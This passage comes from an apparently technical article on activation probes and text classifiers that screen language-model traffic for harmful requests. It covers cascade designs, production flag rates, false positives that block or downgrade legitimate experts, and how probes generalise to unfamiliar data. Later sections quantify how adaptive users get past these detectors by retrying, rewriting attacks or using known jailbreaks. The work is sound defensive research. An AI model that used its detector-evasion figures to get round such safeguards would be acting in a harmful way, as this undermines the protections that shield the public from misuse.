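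The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers advise caution about ranking them. For the probe, the interval shows how much the result might change if they trained another 100 probes and chose the best. For Flash, it reflects only the limited size of the test set. They also plotted cost against error by trying many thresholds on the test set, which can make the best setting look better than it would on new data. They did not consider this a serious problem because they varied only one quantity. The saving in cost is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the cascade may not make fewer errors than Flash.

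Having a language model check uncertain cases doesn't always help experts, whose harmless requests are likely to fall into that uncertain band. On short hard negatives, Flash flagged 14.09%, about twice as many as the selected probe, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.71%, the same as the probe. Flash was still the better second stage overall because it missed fewer attacks than Pro and cost less, but a developer with many customers in security might prefer a different second stage.

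The language model outputs yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. A developer can change its prompt instead, but this has a similar effect to moving a threshold. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts, and none reduced both kinds of error. The prompts that made the model flag fewer ordinary requests also made it miss more attacks.

### Anthropic's production cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' final system uses a linear probe as its first stage, but the probe never blocks anything by itself. It scores the exchange as Claude writes the reply. When its score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two detectors' totals before the sigmoid:

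final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

Suppose the probe escalates exchanges with a total above −1, and the system blocks those with a final total above 0. Both thresholds are invented.

| Probe total | Classifier total | Final total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 | −0.70 | Escalated, then passed |
| +2 | +1 | +1.55 | Escalated, then blocked |
| −2 | +6 | Not calculated | Passed without escalation |

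In the first row, the text classifier prevents a false positive. In the last row, its score would have outweighed the probe's and brought the final total to +1.60, but the classifier never receives the exchange.

The second stage cannot recover a harmful exchange that the first stage does not escalate. If the first stage escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. The false positive rates multiply too. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

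The first threshold should be low, because escalating a harmless exchange takes some computation and perhaps a short delay, while passing a harmful one can't be undone at that point. In an earlier cascade made of two text classifiers, the researchers set the first threshold to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. A threshold set this way protects only against attacks that resemble the test data. A form of harm that the probe doesn't recognise will not reach the second stage, even if the text classifier there would have caught it.

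A detector that scores the exchange again at each token reduces this problem. It may pass an exchange at the start of a reply and escalate it a few sentences later, when the harmful content appears. A cascade that checks only the request, like the one in the Gemini study, cannot escalate an exchange it has passed unless the user writes again.

In production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10 million exchanges, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would flag 5,000, so the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives. Blocking every exchange the probe escalates at this threshold would make the service unusable.

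### Why combining different detectors helps

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each detector's total contains random error of the same size, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. With equal weights:

typical error of the average = typical error of one detector × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging reduces the typical error by only 3% if ρ is 0.9, but by 19% if ρ is 0.3. With smaller errors, the developer can catch more of the harmful exchanges while flagging the same number of harmless ones.

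Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe agrees less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agree with each other. This is only indirect evidence that the probe makes different mistakes, because two accurate detectors should agree on most exchanges, and a poor detector would also agree less with a good one. Their comparison of combined detectors is more direct evidence. When each combination flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed the fewest harmful replies, far fewer than either missed alone. Adding a smaller text classifier to the Haiku-based one helped only modestly, though it required more computation.

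The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure its performance, which somewhat inflates the results for the combinations. The bias is probably small for the probe and classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. The experiment does not show whether the two detectors also make different mistakes on harmless scientific requests. If both react to the same technical words, combining them will do little to keep a chemist's harmless requests from being flagged.

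### Production flag rates and compute costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic but its decisions don't affect users. They compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in its summary of the work.

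The paper's own comparison of four systems shows a smaller improvement. The last column applies each flag rate to 10 million exchanges.

| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | Production traffic flagged | Flags in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
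| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The final system raised about 32% fewer flags than the last-generation system that the researchers built for this study. It flagged about 39% more traffic than the cascade without probes, but it needed roughly an eighth of the computation and held up best against attempts to defeat it.

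The flag rates are only roughly comparable. According to an appendix, they come from the first week after each system went into production, but the main text describes a month of shadow deployment for the final one. The systems also guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask about different things. The researchers set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, yet one flagged 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%. Two detectors with the same flag rate on a public dataset can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on a real service.

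Most of the compute savings come from replacing the first text classifier with a probe. In the cascade without probes, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and read everything, while the second read about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit for each exchange it reads, the first stage averages 0.33 units per exchange across all traffic and the second adds 0.10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. The probe removes almost all of the first stage's compute. The second stage then reads 5.5% of traffic and uses 0.055 units, about an eighth of the original 0.43.

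Anthropic estimates that the final system would increase computation by about 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4. The 2025 system increased it by 23.7%. The two sources are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

### Choosing what happens after a flag

Developers partly determine how bad a false positive is by how they respond to a flag, though the rule for setting the threshold takes this as given. They can refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model, pause for another check, or ask a person to review it. They can also give verified professionals a version with fewer restrictions.

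Suppose that answering a harmful request does 10,000 units of damage and refusing a harmless one does 10. Passing the request to a weaker model does 2 units of damage if it is harmless, because the user still gets most of an answer, and 3,000 if it is harmful. The best response then depends on the odds that the request is harmful:

| Odds that the request is harmful | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
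| Below 1 in 3,500 | Answer normally |
| Between 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 375 | Use the weaker model |
| Above 1 in 375 | Refuse |

If refusal were the only option, the developer would refuse exchanges with a probability of harm above 1 in 1,000. With the weaker model available, the developer intervenes in more exchanges but refuses fewer. A harmless user loses a fifth as much when the weaker model answers as when the request is refused. But if the developer sets the threshold so low that the weaker model answers more than five times as many harmless users as would have been refused, harmless users lose more overall.

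Anthropic handles many flagged requests by switching to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. Anthropic does not say whether the classifiers that trigger these switches read activations, but the switch looks the same to the user either way.

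One false positive can affect more than one answer, because after a switch the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Even then, the original request remains in the conversation and may trigger another switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

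How much a switch harms the user depends on whether the weaker model can do the job. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic expects the Opus models to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests. But it warns security users to "expect high fallback rates" even though Fable 5 can help with routine security work. A switch that a student might hardly notice may take away the capability a drug designer was paying for.

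Switching can also make a model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about Fable 5's launch in June, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. Professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered.

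Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Anthropic's programming interface (API) also blocks other flagged exchanges by default, because customers have to set up switching themselves. Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear as refusals, but Anthropic's developer guide describes a category field that customers can use to find out which classifier is interrupting their work.

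A false positive can also cost a user money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before Claude produces any output, so a biologist whose legitimate request is blocked by mistake still pays for it. It also charges for blocked attempts to extract reasoning and blocked requests about developing frontier language models, but not for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic says that charging helps disrupt coordinated attacks and that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

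When a detector flags an exchange, the service can pause the reply for another check. A harmless user then has only a short wait, provided that the check clears the exchange. OpenAI has added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to the security company NeuralTrust, which draws on OpenAI's system card, the service pauses the reply if activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block it or continue. The first flag therefore sends the exchange to another check, like an escalation in a cascade.

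The final decision can still be wrong. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users. Because the figure counts potentially harmful activity, it doesn't show how many blocks were correct. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This takes a harmless user one more step than an automatic switch would, but lets the user decide whether a weaker answer is worth having.

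Pauses are more disruptive when a model works alone for hours. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks on its Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of these checks look for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by the user. When one of them pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. In the API, the task stops. A false positive that delays a ChatGPT user by a minute could therefore lose an API customer a night's work.

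Human reviewers can consider context that a detector handles badly, but when precision is low they spend most of their time on false positives. If each review takes five minutes, checking the 5,090 flags in the opening example would take about 424 hours and find 90 harmful exchanges. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, finding the same 90 would take about 3,170 hours. Reviewing all 550,000 exchanges that a probe escalates would take nearly 46,000 hours, so people can realistically check only the exchanges still flagged after the automated stages. Users also lose some privacy and would have to wait for an answer. Human review is therefore better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to close an account after several flags.

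Giving verified professionals broader access reduces false positives among the experts whom detectors flag most often. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for defensive security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the service may reroute requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, when its automated systems mistake them for misuse, and that individuals and organisations can avoid this through the pilot. In August, the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of Sol for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models.

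Anthropic offers the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards that allow more security and life-science work, and Anthropic limits it to its trusted access programmes. Anthropic has since opened its Cyber Verification Program to applications for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

These programmes make false positives less disruptive only for people who can join them. When Anthropic announced more support for academic scientists in August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on wider access. Its life-science programme now accepts applications from organisations.

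Developers can also vary their safeguards without a formal application. Anthropic considers signals of an account's trustworthiness, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The cost rule supports this if the signals are accurate, because the same score implies a higher probability of harm in a group with a higher base rate. If the signals are wrong, an honest user may face repeated false positives.

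## Testing on unfamiliar requests and against simpler detectors

A threshold gives the error rates a developer expects only if live requests resemble the ones used to set it. Developers often test a detector by shuffling their labelled requests, training on most and testing on the rest. Activation probes classify nearly every request correctly in this kind of test, but so do much simpler detectors. The scores can also fall sharply on requests from another source.

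### How a probe can score 99% without detecting harm

A developer might take harmful requests from a list of forbidden questions and harmless ones from a set of instructions such as "Summarise this article". A probe that detects only whether a request is a question would score close to 100% on held-out requests from the same two sources. On a real service, it would flag ordinary questions and miss harmful instructions.

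In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found failures that fit this pattern. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven open models. Each training set combined one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 requests from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training: Dolly (harmless instructions), HarmBench and AdvBench (both harmful requests).

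| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |

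The paper describes falls in accuracy of 15 to 99 points, but its results show that accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points on harmful ones, so most of the new errors were false negatives. Both Gemma probes in the table flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly requests than of the harmful HarmBench requests. Flagging requests at random would have done better, so a badly placed threshold can't be the only problem.

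Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased them so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17% for requests derived from AdvBench and HarmBench. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the phrasing. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests that contain alarming vocabulary.

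A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, and usually above 95%. A detector could therefore pass the test without access to a language model's activations, although this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

Three of the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when the researchers asked them directly whether the requests were safe. Both datasets are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, the result suggests that the probes missed information that the models could use.

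### Leaving out whole datasets

A probe trained on one harmful source and one harmless source can easily learn a difference between the sources other than harmfulness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a much broader mixture of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to get past safeguards, and malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents that a model processes. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

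| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of harmful and harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly's instructions and 17.4% of ordinary emails from the Enron collection. In one dataset of attacks on tool-using assistants, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks when it read Llama's activations and none when it read those of the smallest Qwen model.

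The loss of accuracy may arise partly because probes can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from Llama's activations was right 89.1% of the time. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the source often reveals the label. But accuracy still fell when Fomin looked only at datasets that mix the two. Removing 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, and seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the loss.

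Testing a probe on datasets left out of its training also makes the comparison with text classifiers more realistic. Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, and the Llama probe flagged 3.7% at a threshold of 0.9.

| Kind of prompt | Llama Guard caught | Probe caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | 28.9% | 59.5% |
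| Instructions hidden in other material | 27.4% | 53.1% |

Meta trained Llama Guard to judge conversations, so its weak result on hidden instructions is unsurprising. A developer who mainly wants to stop plainly worded harmful requests would prefer Llama Guard, even though the probe did better on the other two kinds.

### Asking the model to classify the request

If a model can recognise harm when asked, asking it before reading its activations may help a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on three open models. They appended a 29-token instruction to each request, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction. A service using this method can then restore the state it saved before adding the instruction, so the answer the user receives doesn't change.

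With one dataset left out at a time, the instruction raised AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, raised it by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The table gives the average share of malicious prompts caught across nine datasets at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | No added text | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
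| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

For Llama, the two instructions had nearly the same effect on AUROC, but one raised the detection rate by 20 points and the other lowered it by 8. A developer comparing them by AUROC would have seen little reason to choose one over the other.

The remedy takes little compute, but even in the best result in the table, about half of the malicious prompts go undetected. It is also unclear how much the classification itself helps probes that combine many tokens. Added text improved these probes in 110 of 120 comparisons, but irrelevant text often helped about as much as the instruction to classify. For one Gemma probe that takes maximum values across tokens, a remark about the ocean raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.953, and the instruction to classify raised it to 0.954.

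### Latent Guard's formula

Latent Guard, the detector built by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't learn weights as a probe does. It compares a request's activations with two averages. In the version that Mishra and colleagues reproduced, one average comes from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and the other from 100 harmless requests that it answered. If hₗ is the request's activation at layer l, μₗ⁺ the harmful average and μₗ⁻ the harmless average, then:

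score = (1 / (L + 1)) Σₗ [cos(hₗ, μₗ⁺) − cos(hₗ, μₗ⁻)], for l from 0 to L

The detector flags a request if the score is at least 0, meaning the request's activations point at least as much towards the harmful average as towards the harmless one. Suppose activations held only two numbers and, at one layer, the harmful average was (3, 1), the harmless average (1, 3) and the request (2, 1). The request's cosines with the two averages would be 0.99 and 0.71, a difference of 0.28. If the only other layer gave a difference of −0.10, the score would be the average of the two, 0.09, and the detector would flag the request.

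Latent Guard can read either the end of the request or the point just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues chose the end of the request and reported that Latent Guard performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3. For example, using Qwen2's activations, it caught 75% of persuasively worded harmful requests that the model had answered, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But each detector used its own threshold, so these figures don't show which one ranks requests better.

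### Comparing detectors at a matched false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues ran Latent Guard at its published threshold on harmful and harmless requests written in the same jailbreak style, and showed that a detector's own threshold can be misleading.

| Detector | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard reading Qwen3-32B | 80% | 3% |
| Latent Guard reading Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 79% |
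| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 7% |

Latent Guard is close to guessing on both Gemma and Qwen. If a detector flags requests at random, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%. Latent Guard's add up to 90% on Gemma and 83% on Qwen, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3. Counting only missed requests would be misleading, because Latent Guard would look excellent on Gemma and useless on Qwen.

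To make a fair comparison, the researchers matched every detector to the model's own refusals. They used 2,248 reworded prompts (1,712 harmful and 536 harmless) and 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the rewording made harmful requests look less harmful or harmless requests look more harmful.

| Group of prompts | Number | Refused by the typical model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with changes to surface wording | 662 | 65% |
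| Harmful, with a persuasive justification | 750 | 5% |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak style | 300 | 24% |
| Harmless, in a jailbreak style | 300 | 4% |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 236 | 4% |

Gemma-3-12B, for example, refused 18 of the 536 harmless prompts, so every detector for that model had to flag 18 as well. The researchers used this method to compare 38 activation readers that varied in technique, training set and reading position.

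The researchers also trained three text classifiers on the same examples as the probes, 2,000 per class. One used word frequencies, and the other two used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small general-purpose model produces to represent a text's meaning. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard as published | End of the request | 22.5% | 0.62 |
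| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | End of the request | 31.5% | 0.81 |
| The model's own refusal | (its reply) | 32.1% | – |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 32.7% | 0.79 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 34.9% | 0.81 |
| Neural-network probe | End of the request | 36.0% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% | 0.81 |
| Latent Guard, moved | Just before the reply | 43.9% | 0.78 |

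On held-out requests similar to the training data, all the activation detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even the word-frequency classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98, so that test could not have shown the differences in the table.

The probes that read activations at the end of the request did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, so reading activations brought no clear benefit over the whole set. In 13 of the 15 models, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused, and it did not catch more in any of the 15. Training it on 2,000 examples per class instead of 100 raised its AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65, because it relies on averages, which gain little from extra examples.

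Latent Guard did much better just before the reply. Its median gain over refusal within a model was 7.4 points, and the gain was clear in 12 models. The difference between the medians was 11.8 points. The two figures differ because the model in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the other. Latent Guard also caught about 12 points more than the linear probe despite its lower AUROC.

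TypeSafe's hosted classification model, Jev, caught 66.8% after receiving a written definition of harm and some examples. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, and every request needs a paid call, so Jev is not a cheap alternative to a probe. But its result shows that much of the harm the other detectors missed was detectable from the text.

### A judgement of harm or a plan to refuse

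Models tend to refuse harmful requests, so a detector's accuracy can't show whether the detector is responding to harm or to signs that the model will refuse. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at requests that one model refused and another answered.

For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's own refusals on these requests, and let π_BA be the same for B. The test statistic is:

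Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both detectors respond only to the request, and in the same way, they rank the requests identically. But A and B made opposite decisions on every request, so the better that ranking predicts A's refusals, the worse it predicts B's. An AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be 0. If each detector follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs could be 0.8, and Π would then be 0.6.

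On the reworded prompts, the published Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The probability that the model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word, which directly measures whether the model is about to refuse, had a Π of 0.49. So just before the reply, Latent Guard largely measured whether the model would refuse. A low Π does not prove that a detector measures harm, because it could also reflect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

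Latent Guard's training examples help explain this. Its averages come from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so the difference between the averages also reflects refusal. Detectors built to predict refusal caught 40% to 45% of harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard. Training a linear probe on more data about harm made it worse at this position. Its gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and its Π also fell.

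A score that follows refusal can still catch more than the refusals themselves because it also registers cases where the model nearly refused. If r is the share of harmful prompts the model refused, and a and b are the shares the detector catches among refused and answered prompts, then:

gain = (1 − r) × b − r × (1 − a)

At the median rates, the model refuses 32% of prompts, and the detector flags 94% of the refused prompts and 18% of the answered ones. Compared with using refusal itself as the detector, this gains 12 percentage points from answered prompts and loses 2 from missed refusals.

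The audit of supposed answers showed that the model had not really answered many of those prompts, partly because string matching (the search for stock refusal phrases) missed refusals worded differently. That audit did not focus on prompts the detector had flagged, so the researchers also read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts. Two were refusals worded differently, about half were hedged or sanitised answers, and three or four complied outright. The detector catches some genuine failures, but the sample is too small to say how many.

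Because Latent Guard follows the model's refusals, it also copies the model's mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard did not flag it at that point. The copying matters more when a persuasive justification convinces the model to help with something harmful. In each of three models, Latent Guard at both positions and Llama Guard 3 all missed between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed prompts, and the model answered them.

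### Where activations had an advantage

Persuasive framing also produced the clearest evidence in favour of activations. On these prompts, the linear probe at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. This advantage required 2,000 training examples per class. With only 500, the activation detectors at this position did worse than the embedding classifier on the reworded prompts as a whole.

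Reading activations also helped with harmless prompts that contained alarming words. When the researchers matched false-alarm rates on these prompts alone, the share of harmful prompts the linear probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. The best text classifier trained on the same examples exceeded the model's refusal rate by 3.4 points, and Llama Guard 3 exceeded it by 3.1. Much of the probe's harmless training data came from collections of alarming-sounding requests, which made the test easier, but the text classifiers trained on the same data did not benefit in the same way.

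Because the probe gave low scores to alarming but harmless prompts, its threshold could be low without flagging many of them. At that threshold, however, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, while the model refused about 4% of them. Its false positive rate over all 536 harmless prompts would be roughly 35%. When the researchers instead matched the probe's false positive rate on the jailbreak-style prompts to the model's refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts it caught was 7.9 percentage points lower than the share the model refused. A developer might accept this tradeoff if users write ordinary requests with alarming words, but might not if they write elaborate role-play.

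### How far the results apply to production detectors

These error rates may not hold for the detectors that Anthropic and Google have described. Wang and colleagues used small training sets with one source per class. Mishra and colleagues used up to 2,000 examples per class and more varied sources, but their detectors read only one token position. None of the studies covered here tested a detector that reads the model's reply as the model writes it, and their prompts were much shorter than those on which averaging probes failed in the Gemini study.

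Production designs may perform better on unfamiliar data. David and Fomin used open models to test the kinds of multi-token probe used in the Gemini study. Without any added instruction, these probes had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 on held-out datasets. For Llama, they reached at least 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe reading one token. Combining tokens therefore seems to reduce the loss in performance, though it doesn't remove it.

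Mishra and colleagues compared individual detectors, not combinations, so their results are no reason to reject a system like Anthropic's, which combines a probe with a text classifier whose errors seem less correlated with the probe's. But because of those results, it makes sense to test the combination on unfamiliar sources.

### A test procedure

A developer can combine the methods from these studies into one test:

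1. **Hold out whole sources.** Train on all but one dataset, test on that one, and repeat. Keep every version of the same request on one side of the split. Include sources that resemble the service's own traffic, because public datasets may differ from it in ways that none of them reveals.

2. **Match harmful and harmless requests.** Write pairs that share their topic, length and phrasing but differ in whether an answer would cause harm. Apply the same rewording to both. Then paraphrase each request without changing its meaning, and check that its score stays about the same.

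3. **Train simple detectors on the same examples.** A word-frequency classifier shows how much vocabulary alone can achieve, and a sentence-embedding classifier shows whether activations add anything to a general representation of the text. Include the model's own refusals and a separately trained text classifier. Have people or a capable model judge complete replies, since string matching undercounts refusals.

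4. **Set every detector to flag the same number of harmless requests.** Include hard negatives, and use enough requests for the false positive rate to be reliable. When a detector flags 24 of 536, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. To test a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless requests would produce only about 10 flags. Once the thresholds are fixed, check them on new data.

5. **Report both kinds of error for each group of requests.** The typical model in the matched comparison refused 65% of harmful prompts with changed surface wording but only 5% of those with a persuasive justification. If surface rewording had made up 80% of the harmful prompts and the other two kinds 10% each, the overall share refused would have been about 55% instead of 32%, with no change in any model. The harmless groups need separate figures too, so that a low average doesn't hide a detector that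 blocks most role-play or most questions from security engineers.

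## Measuring protection against users who adapt

Tests on fixed datasets send each request once. A user whose harmful request is blocked can send it again, change it or open a new account. The share of users who eventually succeed can therefore be far higher than the share of harmful requests that a detector misses. To measure that share of users, a developer has to count attempts per person and let testers react to the detector's decisions.

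### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that a detector misses 2% of harmful requests on a fixed test set, and that each attempt by a real user has the same 2% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the earlier ones. With m for the miss rate and n for the number of attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − m)^n

After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the developer closes the account at the third flag, the user fails only if the detector flags each of the first three attempts, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%.

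The same rule, which closes an account at its third flag, also closes some honest users' accounts. The selected probe in the Gemini study flagged 6.71% of short, harmless security requests. If flags were independent, an engineer who sent 50 such requests would have a 66% chance of reaching a third flag. A user who sent 50 ordinary requests, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, would have a chance of about 2 in a million.

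Real attempts are rarely independent, because people repeat earlier attempts, whether or not they worked. The average miss rate is 2% in every row of this table.

| How the misses are spread | Users who succeed within 50 attempts | Users who succeed before a third flag |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 2% chance | 64% | 6% |
| One user in 10 has a 20% chance each time, the rest have none | 10% | 5% |
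| One user in 50 always gets through, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Correlation lowers both percentages, but the users who succeed get far more harmful answers. Without account closures, the detector lets through an average of one harmful answer per user over 50 attempts in all three rows. Closing accounts at the third flag cuts that average to 0.06 in the top row. In the bottom row the average stays at 1, because the detector never flags the successful users.

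The rule for closing accounts protects less when users can open new ones. If attempts are independent, a user who goes through ten accounts has a 45% chance of succeeding before the last one closes, and with 17 accounts the chance is back to 64%. Without the rule, a user who made 50 attempts on each of ten accounts would almost certainly succeed. New accounts don't help the users in the bottom row whose attempts always fail, unless a successful user shares the method with them.

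Users can also learn from being blocked. If each block raised the next attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, a user would have a 12% chance of succeeding before a third flag and a 69% chance within ten attempts. A fixed test set can't measure this effect because its requests don't change in response to the detector.

### Automatically rewritten attacks in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on 431 attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to evade detection. Because rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, an automated grader checked that the guarded model's response to each was still harmful. They also applied publicly known jailbreaks to the short attacks, which produced 17,108 test requests.

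The last column of the table is calculated from the rewritten attacks, assuming that attempts are independent and that an account closes at the third flag.

| Detector | Rewritten attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Success before a third flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 42.46% | 2.41% | 1.23% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87% | 10.64% | 0.2% | 71% |
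| Final AlphaEvolve design | 27.61% | 11.28% | 1.72% | 62% |
| Rolling-means training, single-token maximum in use | 22.97% | 3.58% | 1.85% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.65% | 8.74% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Linear probe with EMA | 14.15% | 2.95% | 13.55% | 37% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 3.94% | 0.8% | 43.97% | 11% |

The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks. A developer who tested only on published methods would have chosen the probe and overestimated its protection. Closing accounts at the third flag also gives little protection, because a user who gets through 42% of the time will usually succeed before then.

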